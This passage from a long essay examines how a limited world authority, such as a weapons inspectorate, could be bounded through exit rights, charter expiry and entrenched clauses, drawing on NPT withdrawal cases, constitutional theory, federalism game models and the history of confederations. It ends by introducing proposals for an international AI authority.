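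Both arguments describe the same bargaining. Suppose membership is worth *b* to a member, and it would lose a further *c* through the disruption of leaving. It will put up with any burden smaller than *b* + *c*. An orderly exit procedure reduces *c*, so the centre has to treat the member better. But if the other members would lose *L* by its departure, it can demand concessions worth almost *L* for staying. A right of exit therefore gives most protection to the members whose departure would hurt the others most, and very little to a small island state.

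Experience with international organisations fits this. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that organisations usually survive the departure of a dominant regional power, and that many of these powers return, often after reforms. Whether leaving served to discipline the organisation or to blackmail it depends on what the reforms were.

### When a dangerous member leaves

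In a weapons authority, the members with the largest *L* are the ones most able to build the weapons. The NPT allows a country to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it with one day left. In January 2003 it announced that it was withdrawing and needed to give only one more day's notice, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

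A government can also use its right to withdraw from a treaty as a threat, without withdrawing. Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later, Haqqin.az's *Иран готов экстренно выйти из ДНЯО* (2026) reported that Ebrahim Azizi, chair of the parliament's national security committee, had said the withdrawal bills were ready and could pass urgently once the leadership decided.

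How much one departure matters depends on who leaves and whether others follow. In a hypothetical case, ten states are able to make a catastrophic pathogen, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a disaster without inspection and a 0.1 percent chance with it. With all ten inside the authority, the yearly risk is about 1 percent. If one leaves, the risk rises to about 1.9 percent, still far below the 9.6 percent risk with no authority. But states are not equally dangerous, and the one that leaves will often be the one that most wants the weapon. If fear then drives its rivals to leave too, most of the benefit disappears.

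The founders could require a notice period for withdrawal that is longer than the time needed to build a weapon, and keep inspectors in place until it ended. Deudney, whose nuclear union would let members withdraw, relies on a similar delay. A charter could also require a departing state to return any material and equipment it had received as a member. These rules would give the other members warning but could not force a great power to comply.

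Brexit raised a mild version of the question of who keeps nuclear material when a member leaves. Britain also left Euratom, the European nuclear community, which formally owns the civil plutonium and enriched uranium in its member countries. Britain was storing about 140 tonnes of separated plutonium, the largest civilian stock in the world. The withdrawal agreement ended Euratom's ownership of the material in Britain, and British inspectors took over from European ones. Few people worried, because Britain had been nuclear-armed since 1952, but the same clause would be much more worrying if the departing country had no nuclear weapons and wanted them.

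### What happens to weapons, data and staff

When the League of Nations closed in 1946, it gave its buildings and archives to the new United Nations. A security authority would also leave weapons, and if it kept them at its own bases, the host governments could seize them. The charter could require the authority to destroy its arsenal before the closing date, but the authority would then be weakest in its last months, when members would be most tempted to rearm.

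Inspectors also collect dangerous knowledge that must be secured when their agency closes. When the Security Council closed its Iraqi inspection commission in 2007, it told the Secretary-General to keep strict control of archive material that could help others make weapons. This was possible because the UN outlived the commission. Former staff also take knowledge with them. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia founded a centre in Moscow that paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, to give them less reason to sell their skills abroad.

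Dissolving the authority safely therefore requires a successor to guard the archives, account for the material and perhaps pay the experts. Dissolution becomes a weaker limit as the successor takes over more of the authority's work.

### A fifteen-year charter

Suppose all 193 UN members belong to the weapons inspectorate, and its charter lapses after fifteen years unless two thirds of them vote to renew it. Renewal needs 129 votes, so any 65 countries can end the authority by voting no or staying away. Those could be the 65 least populous countries, which together have about 1 percent of the world's people.

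Africa's 54 countries would need only eleven allies to block renewal, and might demand cheaper vaccines or more development aid in return for their votes. Their demands could be reasonable, as the Arab states' were in 1995. A great power has only one vote, but it could announce in the final months that it would admit no inspectors under a renewed charter unless its demands were met. The other members would then have to choose between giving in and renewing an inspectorate that couldn't inspect a great power. The charter must also specify whether renewal binds members that voted against it. If it does, no country can use expiry to leave on its own; otherwise, every member gets a chance to leave every fifteen years.

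Even a popular authority might fail to be renewed. If each renewal has a 90 percent chance of success, the authority has a 53 percent chance of surviving the six renewals that fall within a century (0.9⁶). That risk is worth taking only if members are clearly less likely to renew an authority that has become abusive. An abusive authority might improve its chances of renewal by threatening opponents with hostile inspections or rewarding friends with lenient ones. A secret ballot would make such bargains harder to enforce, but it would also hide from citizens how their own government voted.

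Holding the vote three years before the charter ends would leave time for a second attempt and make a last-minute ultimatum less frightening. The founders could also give different powers different defaults. Forced entry and sanctions would lapse unless two thirds voted to renew them, while the inventory of dangerous materials, and the cameras and routine visits that keep it accurate, would continue until two thirds voted to stop them. A blocking group could then remove the powers most open to abuse but could not hide a laboratory, so a government with a secret programme would gain less by voting against renewal. However, the surveillance would have no end date, and 65 countries could keep it running even if all the others wanted to stop it.

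## Can limits on a world authority be made permanent?

An expiry date limits an authority by ending it, so founders who want the authority to survive might instead try to make its limits last as long as it does. Suppose the weapons inspectorate's charter forbids inspectors to arrest anyone. If the charter has an ordinary amending clause, a later majority can remove the ban. The founders could require a larger majority to remove it, or declare that nobody may ever do so. Both are forms of entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law, or impossible to change lawfully.

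Entrenchment raises a logical puzzle about whether a charter's amendment rule can change itself or forbid its own change. It also creates a practical dilemma, because members can gradually weaken a limit they can amend, but an unamendable limit may preserve a mistake forever, or members may break it openly and damage the authority of the whole charter.

### Ross, Hart and Suber

Under Article V of the US Constitution, an amendment becomes valid when three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, have ratified it. Suppose 38 states ratified an amendment that lowered the requirement to two-thirds, or 34 states. Most lawyers would see nothing odd in this, but the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1969 that an amending clause cannot authorise its own replacement. Peter Suber, in *Self-Application*, a chapter of a book on the puzzle, presents Ross's argument as an inference. Applied to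 this example, it runs:

1. An amendment is valid if and only if 38 states ratify it (the old Article V).
2. 38 states have ratified the new Article V.
3. Therefore the new Article V is valid, and an amendment is valid if and only if 34 states ratify it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, because an amendment with 35 ratifications would be valid under only one of them. Consistent premises cannot validly lead to a conclusion that contradicts one of them. Ross thought every new law gets its validity from an older one through an inference of this kind, so the old clause could not be the source of the new one's authority.

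But countries do change their amending clauses. Ross explained this by supposing that above the constitution is an unwritten rule that nobody could ever change. Under this rule, people must obey the authority that the amending clause sets up "until this authority itself points out a successor", and then obey the successor. Suber, in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, objects that a wish to avoid contradiction is no evidence that such a rule exists.

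The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had answered an earlier version of the argument in 1964. He saw no conflict between the two clauses because they apply to different periods, the old one until its replacement and the new one afterwards. He also doubted that making a law is a deduction. Ross replied that the separate periods only prevent the two clauses from being in force together. According to Suber's *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, Ross still saw a logical contradiction between the new clause and the clause that was supposed to authorise it.

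Hart's answer works if the first premise includes a date. The premise could be that an amendment is valid if it followed the procedure in force on the day it was adopted. The new Article V meets that test with 38 ratifications, later amendments can meet it with 34, and the contradiction disappears. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) similarly argues that self-reference in constitutions represents a time dimension that basic logic leaves out. But Hart and Ross were probably closer than either thought, because the dated premise looks much like Ross's unwritten rule. It stands above both versions of Article V and stays the same when they change.

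Suber accepts the contradiction but argues that it does no harm. He develops Hart's theory that law ultimately rests on acceptance by officials and the people, who can accept a change that a logician would reject. His best evidence is that 47 American states have amended their own amending clauses without any court objecting that this was contradictory. Nobody has yet amended Article V itself.

The harder question is whether an amending power can forbid its own future use. It resembles the riddle about whether God can make a stone too heavy for God to lift. Either answer limits the power, because if it can bind itself forever, there will be a rule it cannot change, and if it can't, there is already a rule it cannot make. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited power. A legislature with "continuing" power can make any law except one that irrevocably binds its successors. The British Parliament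 is traditionally thought to have this kind. A legislature with "self-embracing" power can permanently give away some of its power. Hart thought only a country's legal practice could show which kind its legislature has.

Suber (1999) concludes in *Self-Reference in Law* that the people can always repeal what they have enacted, so the only limit they cannot remove is their inability to bind themselves irrevocably. A clause that forbids its own amendment therefore lasts only while enough people and officials treat it as binding. AI enforcers might one day uphold a limit regardless of what people accept, but a written limit depends on whether members, judges and staff would refuse to go along with its repeal.

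### The two-step route

Article V of the US Constitution ends by providing that no state may lose "its equal Suffrage in the Senate" without its consent. The official annotated Constitution (US Government Publishing Office, 2022) describes this as one of two subjects that the article makes unamendable. Wyoming therefore has as many senators as California, which has more than sixty times as many people.

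Suber, in *Omnipotence and Immutability*, points out that no clause forbids repealing the sentence that guarantees states equal votes in the Senate. Thirty-eight states could ratify an amendment deleting it, which by itself would not change any state's votes. They could then ratify a second amendment allocating Senate seats by population. The other twelve states could vote against both amendments and still lose their equal votes. A court might hold that the sentence implicitly bars its own repeal, since it would otherwise be nearly pointless, but the Supreme Court has never had to decide. The legal scholar Lester Orfield suggested that only a unanimous vote of the states could repeal it.

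Portugal has removed protected provisions by amendment. Its 1976 constitution listed subjects that no amendment could change, including public ownership of the main means of production. In 1989 parliament removed that item from the list, which allowed privatisation. Judges and scholars raised no serious objection, because by then few people wanted to keep it.

Drafters can stop later lawmakers from repealing a ban on amendment and then the limit it protects by writing a clause that also covers itself, such as "nobody may amend this limit or this sentence". But lawmakers could still get round the limit without amending it. Congress and the states could leave every state with two senators but transfer the Senate's powers to the House of Representatives. A world assembly could do the same to a council in which small countries had equal votes. To prevent this, the drafters would have to protect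 the council's powers as well as its seats, and each addition would lengthen the list of provisions that nobody could correct.

A government can also get past a limit by changing who votes on it. South Africa's founding law of 1909 protected the non-racial franchise in the Cape. Parliament could remove it only by a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together, and could change that requirement only by the same vote. In 1951 the government used ordinary majorities to put Coloured voters, as the law called people of mixed descent, on a separate roll. The highest court struck the law down the next year. The government then enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89, filled it with supporters and got its two-thirds in 1956.

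A bloc of countries could try something similar in a world authority. The Soviet Union obtained separate UN seats for two of its own republics in 1945. Suppose the charter requires the consent of three-quarters of the 193 members, or 145, to change the limits, and a bloc has 140. If the bloc could admit nineteen friendly new members by a simple majority, it would have 159 votes out of 212, exactly three-quarters. The rules on admission would therefore need as much protection as the limits themselves.

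### Germany, India and Honduras

Unamendable clauses have become common. Yaniv Roznai's *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* reports that 53 percent of the constitutions enacted between 1989 and 2013 had them.

Germany's "eternity clause" is the best-known permanent limit on constitutional amendment. In 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws, even laws that departed from the constitution. It passed the measure by the two-thirds majority that the constitution required, after the police had arrested or driven out the communist deputies. The 1949 constitution therefore includes the clause, which forbids any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity and democracy or the division of the country into states. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has never annulled an amendment under the clause, but it has used the clause to limit European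 integration. It ruled in 2009 that Germany could not join a European federal state unless its people adopted a new constitution. Joining a world federation would presumably require a new constitution too. No German government has seriously tried to break the clause, so nobody knows how much it would withstand.

India's constitution contains no such clause. In 1973 its Supreme Court ruled seven to six that parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not destroy its "basic structure". The government promptly passed over three judges from the majority and made one of the dissenters chief justice. In 1976, during Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's state of emergency, parliament amended the constitution to say that its amending power had no limits and that no court could question an amendment. The Court struck down both provisions in 1980.

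The doctrine has therefore survived a direct attack. But at the height of the emergency the same Court had ruled that prisoners could not challenge their detention, and voters, not the Court, removed Gandhi in 1977. In 2015 the Court used the doctrine to annul an amendment that would have reduced judges' control over the appointment of new judges, although Parliament had passed it almost unanimously. A world court with a similar doctrine could decide which of its own powers nobody may take away, and the members could not overrule it even by amending the charter.

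Honduras's 1982 constitution had an exceptionally strict term limit, which barred anyone who had been president from serving again. An official who proposed changing this lost office at once and could not hold another for ten years. A separate article prohibited amending the ban or the article itself. In 2009 the army put President Manuel Zelaya on a plane to Costa Rica after he pursued a vote on calling a constitutional assembly, which opponents saw as a way round the ban. In 2012 Congress, then led by Juan Orlando Hernández, removed four of the five judges who heard constitutional cases. Although no majority in Congress could lawfully have removed the ban, the reshaped five-judge panel set it aside in 2015 on the ground that it violated human rights. Hernández, by then president, won a second term in a disputed election two years later.

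### How presidents get past their limits

The Honduran case fits a wider pattern. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) traced the strategies of 234 presidents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their permitted time in office tried to stay, or about half if the strongest democracies are excluded. None ignored the constitution outright. Two-thirds of the attempts involved amending it. Other presidents adopted a new constitution and claimed that the count started again, asked judges to reinterpret the limit, delayed an election or installed a successor they hoped to control.

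About a third of the presidents who tried to overstay their terms failed. Public resistance usually stopped them, as in Burkina Faso, where protesters burned the parliament building. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court in the study that stopped a president from overstaying. Courts helped the president stay in 30 percent of the successful attempts.

Forty percent of the attempts to amend a term limit failed, but only one attempt to remove a limit through the courts did. Versteeg and colleagues explain that amendments are highly visible, which gives the opposition something to organise against. An unamendable clause may therefore do harm by ruling out the method that the public most often defeats and leaving presidents to use the courts. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because presidents probably go to court mainly when they already control the judges. Still, a world authority's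 founders should worry at least as much about who can interpret a limit as about who can amend it.

*Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020) argues that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a limit that makes them step down for a time than one that bars them for life, because they can hope to return. Their time out of office also gives rivals a chance to grow stronger. A world authority might similarly be more willing to accept being refused a power if it could ask again in ten years, though an institution may not behave like an ambitious politician.

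### Permanent mistakes

The other subject that Article V protected, the slave trade, shows that founders can be badly wrong about which arrangements deserve to last. Until 1808 no amendment could let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. Because this protection had an end date, Congress was able to ban the trade from 1 January 1808. In March 1861, to try to stop the southern states from seceding, Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently protected slavery within the states from any future amendment. Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant.

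Permanent limits can also fail to account for technology that nobody foresaw. If a charter permanently confined inspectors to uranium, plutonium and a list of known pathogens, they could not examine a machine that made new pathogens from digital instructions. Members would have to accept the danger or break the charter.

The American founders broke a charter that was too hard to amend. The Articles of Confederation called the union perpetual and required every state legislature to agree to any change. In 1782 Rhode Island alone blocked a proposed import duty that would have given the union its own income. The delegates at Philadelphia then wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine of the thirteen states ratified it, which was unlawful under the Articles. It became law because people accepted it, as Suber's theory would predict. Few now regret the result, but a world assembly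 that wanted to get rid of its limits could replace its charter in the same way.

An unamendable clause also normally lasts no longer than the constitution that contains it. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, found that only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years. If the risk of replacement were constant, about 3 percent would last a century (0.5 to the power of 100/19). Constitutions last longer in stable regions, and Brian Christopher Jones puts the average life of 95 constitutions in Western Europe and North America at 43 years. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identifies ambitious executives as a principal threat and finds that wars and other crises also destabilise constitutions.

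### One charter for the whole world

When a national leader breaks a constitution, other countries sometimes intervene. In January 2017 President Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia refused to leave office after losing an election. Troops from other West African countries crossed the border, and he went into exile within days. If a world authority broke its charter, there would be no outside countries to intervene.

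Other countries also help people notice mistakes. Pennsylvania gave itself a single-chamber legislature in 1776 and switched to two chambers in 1790, after watching how other states managed. A single world charter would have no others to compare it with, although members could still experiment on every subject outside its list of powers. A mistake in the charter could therefore go unnoticed for longer, and there would be no outside power to remove it by conquest.

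Both sides of the practical dilemma are therefore worse at world scale, where a broken limit is harder to restore and a bad one is harder to escape. That is a reason to entrench very few rules, and to choose ones that keep correction possible, such as regular elections to the assembly, publication of its decisions and the members' right to vote on renewing the charter. Suber makes the related argument that a legal system loses legitimacy if an unjust change reduces people's ability to change the law later.

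### Delay, repeated votes and separate consent

Founders can make a limit hard to change without making it unchangeable. International IDEA's *Constitutional Amendment Procedures* lists the usual methods: larger majorities, referendums, a requirement to pass the amendment twice, and the consent of states or regions.

Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. The gap gives a panic time to fade and lets voters remove the people who proposed the change. A world assembly could vote twice, five years apart, before it gave inspectors the power of arrest. Delay does little against a majority that lasts longer than the gap. It would also hold up a change that members urgently needed, and an emergency exception would invite stretching, as has happened with Article 122 in the EU.

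Under separate consent, a new power applies only in countries that have accepted it. After the Gulf War revealed how much of Iraq's nuclear programme had been missed, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up an Additional Protocol in 1997 that gave its inspectors wider access. Each country decides whether to join, and more than 140 have joined. Separate consent protects a member from powers it never agreed to, but it also lets the most worrying countries stay out. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016, then stopped in 2021.

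A charter could also make powers harder to add than to remove. For example, adding a power might require two votes five years apart and ratification by three-quarters of the members, while removing one might require only a single two-thirds vote. This would guard against gradual growth and let members undo a mistake. But governments with something to hide would also use the easier procedure, so removing the power to inspect, without which the authority would have no purpose, should be as hard as adding a new power.

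## Is a limited world authority an unstable halfway stage?

A charter's limits last only as long as members are willing to defend them. Some theorists doubt that members would do so for long, and expect a limited world authority either to grow into a world state or to weaken into a league, like Kant's, that governments can ignore.

Suppose a large country turns the weapons inspectors away. If the other members give the inspectorate troops to force its way in, it will have an army that it can later use for other purposes. If they do nothing, other governments will see that they can refuse inspections too. The political scientist William Riker described both tendencies in *Federalism* (1964). He thought that when a union's leaders had more influence than its members' leaders, they tended to gain still more, and that when they had less, they tended to lose it.

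De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007) explain in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* that a strong centre may overwhelm a union's members, while a weak one lets them leave the work to each other until the union falls apart. A remedy for either problem makes the other worse, but they think a union can solve both under some conditions.

### Wendt's five stages

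Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* that every looser arrangement is a stage on the way to a global monopoly of legitimate force. He guessed that a world state would arrive within a hundred years, though his argument does not depend on the date. Wendt (2015) was still defending the idea in a later talk.

Two forces drive his theory. People and nations want recognition, by which he means that others accept them as independent subjects with rights. He thinks they want it about as much as physical safety, since many have risked their lives for it in wars and revolutions. Meanwhile, states that cannot rely on anyone else for protection compete to develop better weapons, so wars become more destructive. The world then passes through five stages:

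1. In a system of states, no state accepts that another has a right to exist. A conqueror faces revolts unless it treats the conquered as equals, and evenly matched states wear each other out until they agree to mutual recognition.
2. In a society of states, governments accept each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars. Their citizens die in these wars and press them to stop.
3. In a world society, states settle their disputes peacefully, but none has to help another against an aggressor.
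4. Under collective security, all of them defend each one. They do so voluntarily, and any of them can leave and rearm.
5. In a world state, the law can compel everyone to respect everyone else's rights.

A bounded authority whose members kept their armies would belong near the fourth stage. Wendt calls the step from there to a world state the most difficult in his argument, because collective security already seems to give people and states the recognition they want. He answers that recognition is not secure while states keep the right to withdraw it, and he gives three reasons why the system would move forward instead of sliding back. People would remember the earlier wars. Governments that already defended one another would find it hard to justify keeping the right to stop. And as destructive weapons spread to small states and private groups, the great powers would become safer under a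 common law than outside it.

The argument depends mostly on the last reason, because the great powers have the most to lose from a world state. Wendt gave North Korea and al-Qaeda as examples of the growing pressure on them. North Korea has since built dozens of warheads, and the United States is no more willing to accept a binding authority than it was in 2003. A great power that fears a small state's weapons can also try to disarm that state by force, as the United States set out to do in Iraq.

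Wendt cites as evidence an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with fewer than 200 when he was writing. But much of that consolidation came through conquest, which nuclear weapons have made far harder, and the number of states rose sharply in the twentieth century. Wendt replies that colonised peoples had to win recognition before they could freely join anything larger. He may be right, but if mergers and break-ups both support the theory, and setbacks can last for any length of time, it is hard to see what evidence would count against it. Shannon and Wendt (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, debated whether the theory leaves room for human choice. Wendt thinks people can choose how and how quickly a world state forms, but not whether it does.

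His world state would also be looser than the name suggests. It could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members, do without a president, and hire national armies to enforce its decisions. A completed European Union on a global scale would qualify. Many federalists would call that a limited authority. But although members would keep their soldiers, they would have to obey its decisions about the use of force, as the American states did when President Eisenhower took command of the Arkansas National Guard.

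Wendt doubts that a world state could remain a despotism, because people denied equal recognition would keep struggling for it. Yet he accepts that unequal orders have survived for long periods, helped by force and by their subjects' belief that they deserved no better. His theory could still be correct even if a world despotism lasted several centuries before it fell.

### Unions without an enemy

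Riker's theory of how federations begin suggests that a limited world authority risks the other failure, decay into a league. He saw a federation as a bargain between politicians who want to enlarge the territory they control without conquering it and others who accept because they fear an outside enemy or hope to share in attacking one. He thought both conditions were present whenever a federation formed. A world union would have nobody outside it to fear or attack. Deudney adds that the dangers people now share arise largely from "the unintended consequences of the actions of everyone", which makes them a poor motive for uniting.

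In *Uniting States*, Parent (2011) reaches a similar conclusion about states that merge voluntarily, and calls their unions "balancing coalitions of last resort". States that face a stronger enemy would rather arm themselves or find allies, and they give up their independence only when these measures look inadequate. For them to unite, the threat must be severe, have no end in sight and affect them all about equally.

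An engineered pathogen could meet all three conditions, but unlike a hostile army, it might come from a member's own laboratory. Members of a military union use their common force against outsiders, whereas a world authority would have to police the governments that pay for it. Each government would want inspectors to be stricter with other members than with itself.

Schwartz (2019), in *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union*, objects that Parent biased his findings by leaving out valid cases, including the United Arab Republic, which Egypt and Syria formed in February 1958. Schwartz argues that domestic threats and the ambitions of leaders can also explain such a union. Syria withdrew in September 1961, according to EBSCO's *Syria and Egypt Form the United Arab Republic*. The case shows that states can unite without a severe outside threat, but it is poor evidence that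 they stay united.

Parent tests the theory on the United States, Switzerland, Sweden–Norway, Gran Colombia and Europe. Gran Colombia, which covered much of northern South America, had broken up by 1831, within about five years of Spain losing its last strongholds on the continent. Sweden and Norway joined in 1814, during the struggle against Napoleon. According to OUPblog, several European unions arose in that period out of economic and military need. Sweden and Norway shared a king and a foreign policy but kept separate parliaments, and Norway left peacefully in 1905.

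These cases suggest that a union loses some of its hold on its members when the danger passes. A world authority would have no outside enemy, so it would be hard to create and its members could easily neglect it. But its leaders would also lack the most common excuse for demanding more power, so Riker's argument gives little support to the fear that a limited authority would grow into a world state.

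### What could hold a union in the middle

A limited authority could last, but its members would have to resist the centre when it grew too strong and support it when it grew too weak to be useful.

Deudney intends negarchy as a third form of order with its own stability, not as a halfway point between anarchy and hierarchy. A centre with no force of its own has little means to start accumulating power. It is more likely to collapse into anarchy, as Craig expects of any world government without a monopoly of weapons. Deudney's main example, the American union to 1861, lasted 72 years. A negarchy can last longer only if its members keep finding it worthwhile to restrain one another, and theories of self-enforcing federalism are attempts to explain when they will.

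Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, observes that rulers respect limits when it is in their interest, which it usually is if citizens will act together against a breach. But a breach rarely hurts everyone, and a ruler can reward some citizens for tolerating what happens to the rest. His example is England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II attacked the Whigs, who had tried to keep his Catholic brother James from the throne, and the Tories supported him. When James became king, he turned on the Tories too. The two parties combined against him in 1688, and the Declaration of Rights the next year listed acts that no future king could commit, so that both parties could recognise the same breach.

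*Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast 2005) applies the idea to unions of states. Members can use a constitution to judge when to act together against the centre, even if no court can force the centre to obey. How well this works depends on what the centre provides, how severely it can punish members that shirk, and how much members would lose by leaving.

### A game with three members

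A small example shows how demanding this can be. Three equal members each receive 10 points a round while the centre respects its limits. The centre can break those limits by taking 6 points from one member, giving 2 to each of the others and keeping 2. A member that resists loses 1 point. Resistance succeeds only if at least two members resist, and the victim then keeps its 6 points.

The victim will resist if it expects help, because with help it would end the round with 9 points instead of 4. The outcome then depends on whether one of the favoured members joins it. Assume that the other favoured member stays out, that the centre picks a new victim at random each round, and that if the centre succeeds once, it will do the same in every later round.

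A favoured member that accepts the bribe has 12 points this round. If it resists, it has 10 − 1 = 9, so resistance costs it 3 points now. In later rounds it would receive 10 if the limits held. If they did not, it would be the victim a third of the time, and would receive on average

(4 + 12 + 12) / 3 = 9.33.

Saving the limits is therefore worth two thirds of a point in every future round. Let *d* be the value that the member puts today on a point in the next round. A point in every future round is then worth *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …, which adds up to *d*/(1 − *d*). The member resists if

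(2/3) × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 3, which gives *d* ≥ 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82.

If resistance takes away 3 points instead of 1, the favoured member gives up 5 points now (12 − 7), and the threshold rises to 7.5/8.5, or about 0.88.

How hard the 0.82 threshold is to meet depends on how long a round lasts. If a round lasts a year, most governments would probably meet it. If a round is a four-year term, they must discount the future by no more than about 5 percent a year. A leader who cares only about holding office, and has an even chance of losing the next election, values the next term at most half as much as this one and will take the bribe.

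Even patient members may fail to act. If the victim expects no help, it has no reason to give up a point to resist, and a favoured member has no reason to resist alone. If both favoured members are willing to help, each would rather the other did it. A charter can reduce this confusion by defining a breach precisely and naming the members that must respond first.

| Version of the game | Value a favoured member must put on the next round |
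|---|---|
| Basic game | 0.82 |
| Resistance costs 3 | 0.88 |
| Centre takes 0.6 and gives 0.2 to each of the others | 0.95 |
| 193 members, one victim a round, 4 points shared among the rest | 0.99 |
| Same victim every round | No value is high enough |

The last row matters most for a world authority. A favoured member that knows it will never be the victim gains 2 points in every round and has no reason to resist. More generally, a member with a chance *v* of being the victim can expect 12 − 8*v* points a round once the limits have gone. If *v* is a quarter or less, that is at least as good as the 10 points it gets under the limits. A great power might well put its own chance below a quarter, and the centre would have an interest in encouraging that belief.

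In this version, adding members makes things worse because each member is less likely to be next. The 0.99 figure is also generous, since it is based on the assumption that two resisters would still be enough among 193 members.

Small breaches are also harder to stop than large ones, because resisting them takes as much effort but prevents less harm. Members that would certainly resist a coup can therefore fail to stop competence creep. Bednar (2008) likewise argues in *The Safeguards of Federalism* that retaliation between governments is too damaging to use against everyday offences, and that threats of it can escalate until the union consists mainly of threats and holdouts.

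Bednar's answer is to combine safeguards. *Redundancy* explains that some will punish too rarely and let offenders carry on, while others will punish so often that members lose patience with the union. The political economist Elinor Ostrom took the lesson of Bednar's work to be that no federal system is robust if it depends on a single remedy. Courts and elections can deal with small breaches without much loss to members, leaving joint resistance for the few breaches that justify it. In the game, a court that reduced members' losses from resisting would lower the threshold. Even if resisting itself caused no losses, the threshold would still be 0.75, because the favoured member would have to give up its bribe.

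### The record of confederations

The history of unions provides a rough test of whether a halfway stage can last. The table lists four well-known confederations that ended and one hybrid that survives.

| Union | Dates | Years | How it ended | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Swiss Confederacy | 1291–1798 | 507 | French invasion | Unitary republic, a confederation again from 1803, a federation from 1848 |
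| Dutch Republic | 1579–1795 | 216 | French invasion and a revolution at home | Unitary republic |
| American Articles of Confederation | 1781–1789 | 8 | The members replaced them | Federation |
| German Confederation | 1815–1866 | 51 | War between Prussia and Austria | Federation under Prussia |
| European Union and its predecessors | 1952 to now | 74 | Still exists | |

All four unions that ended eventually gave way to something more centralised, which seems to support Wendt. But none of them became a state through its centre gradually gathering power. French armies overthrew the Swiss and Dutch unions, Prussia destroyed the German one, and the Americans deliberately replaced theirs because it was too weak.

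The Dutch Republic comes closest to having the restoring forces that a lasting halfway union needs. For two centuries, power moved towards the centre in a crisis and back to the provinces afterwards. Each of the seven provinces had one vote, and important decisions on war and taxes required unanimity. Between 1650 and 1672, and again between 1702 and 1747, most provinces had no stadtholder, the official who usually led the army. Both periods ended when France invaded and the provinces turned to the House of Orange for a commander. The union was also helped by the province of Holland, which paid more than half of the common budget, so it never depended on equal contributions from all the provinces.

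The union under the American Articles of Confederation had no such paymaster. Bednar points out in *The Robust Federation* (2008) that the states formed it for mutual defence. After Britain made peace in 1783, they paid only part of the money Congress requested, a decline that Riker's theory predicts. But the members then built a stronger union even though the danger was less immediate, so a decaying union does not have to end up as a league.

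Germany shows what happens when one member is too strong. In June 1866 the Confederation's assembly voted to mobilise against Prussia. Most of the larger members sided with Austria, the kind of joint resistance the theorists hope for. Prussia declared the Confederation dissolved and won the war in seven weeks. A rule that two resisters are enough assumes that no member can defeat the others.

Observers disagree about what the European Union is. Persuasion's *Out of Many, One Europe* calls the EU's structure "quasi-confederal", whereas Bednar, in *Federal Structure and Potential*, traces its development from a treaty organisation into a federation. The EU has gained powers for decades and survived a debt crisis, a bitter dispute over refugees and Britain's departure. Wendt wrote in 2003 that it was not far from meeting his definition of a state at the regional level, but more than twenty years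 later its members still command their own armies.

French armies ended the two longest-lived unions in the table, but no outside army could end a world union. A world union would also face no outside threat like the French one that kept bringing the Dutch provinces back together, so the length of the Dutch union is weak evidence of how long a global one would last.

### Few cases, chosen by survival

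Five unions are far too few for a reliable estimate. Together they existed for 856 years, and four of them ended, an average of about one ending every 214 years. Even if the risk were constant and the same for every union, four endings would be compatible with an average life from about 85 to 785 years. The old Swiss union accounts for more than half of the 856 years, and without it the average falls to 116 years.

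Long-lived unions are also the ones that people remember. The Peru–Bolivian Confederation (1836–39), the West Indies Federation (1958–62) and the confederation of Senegal and the Gambia (1982–89) all failed quickly, and adding just these three cuts the average from 214 years to 124. The average also depends on the dates chosen. Tradition dates the Swiss union from 1291, when it was an alliance of three rural communities, but a stricter definition would date it from much later.

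The figures count against the claim that a halfway union must soon become a state or fall apart, since several such unions lasted longer than most national constitutions do. They are much weaker evidence on whether such a union can keep its members from fighting. Swiss cantons went to war with one another in 1531, 1656 and 1712, and their confederation survived each time because the damage was small enough to repair. The damage from a nuclear war could be too great to repair, so an authority over nuclear weapons would have to prevent even the first war between its members.

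## What powers would an authority limited to AI need?

Since 2025 several groups have published plans for an international body that would deal only with advanced AI. In these plans, that subject includes chip factories, data centres, academic research and possibly home computers, so limiting the authority to AI would restrict it less than it might seem.

### Three proposals

The fullest draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects human extinction if anyone uses present methods to build AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles to halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern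 the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as one example of such an agreement.

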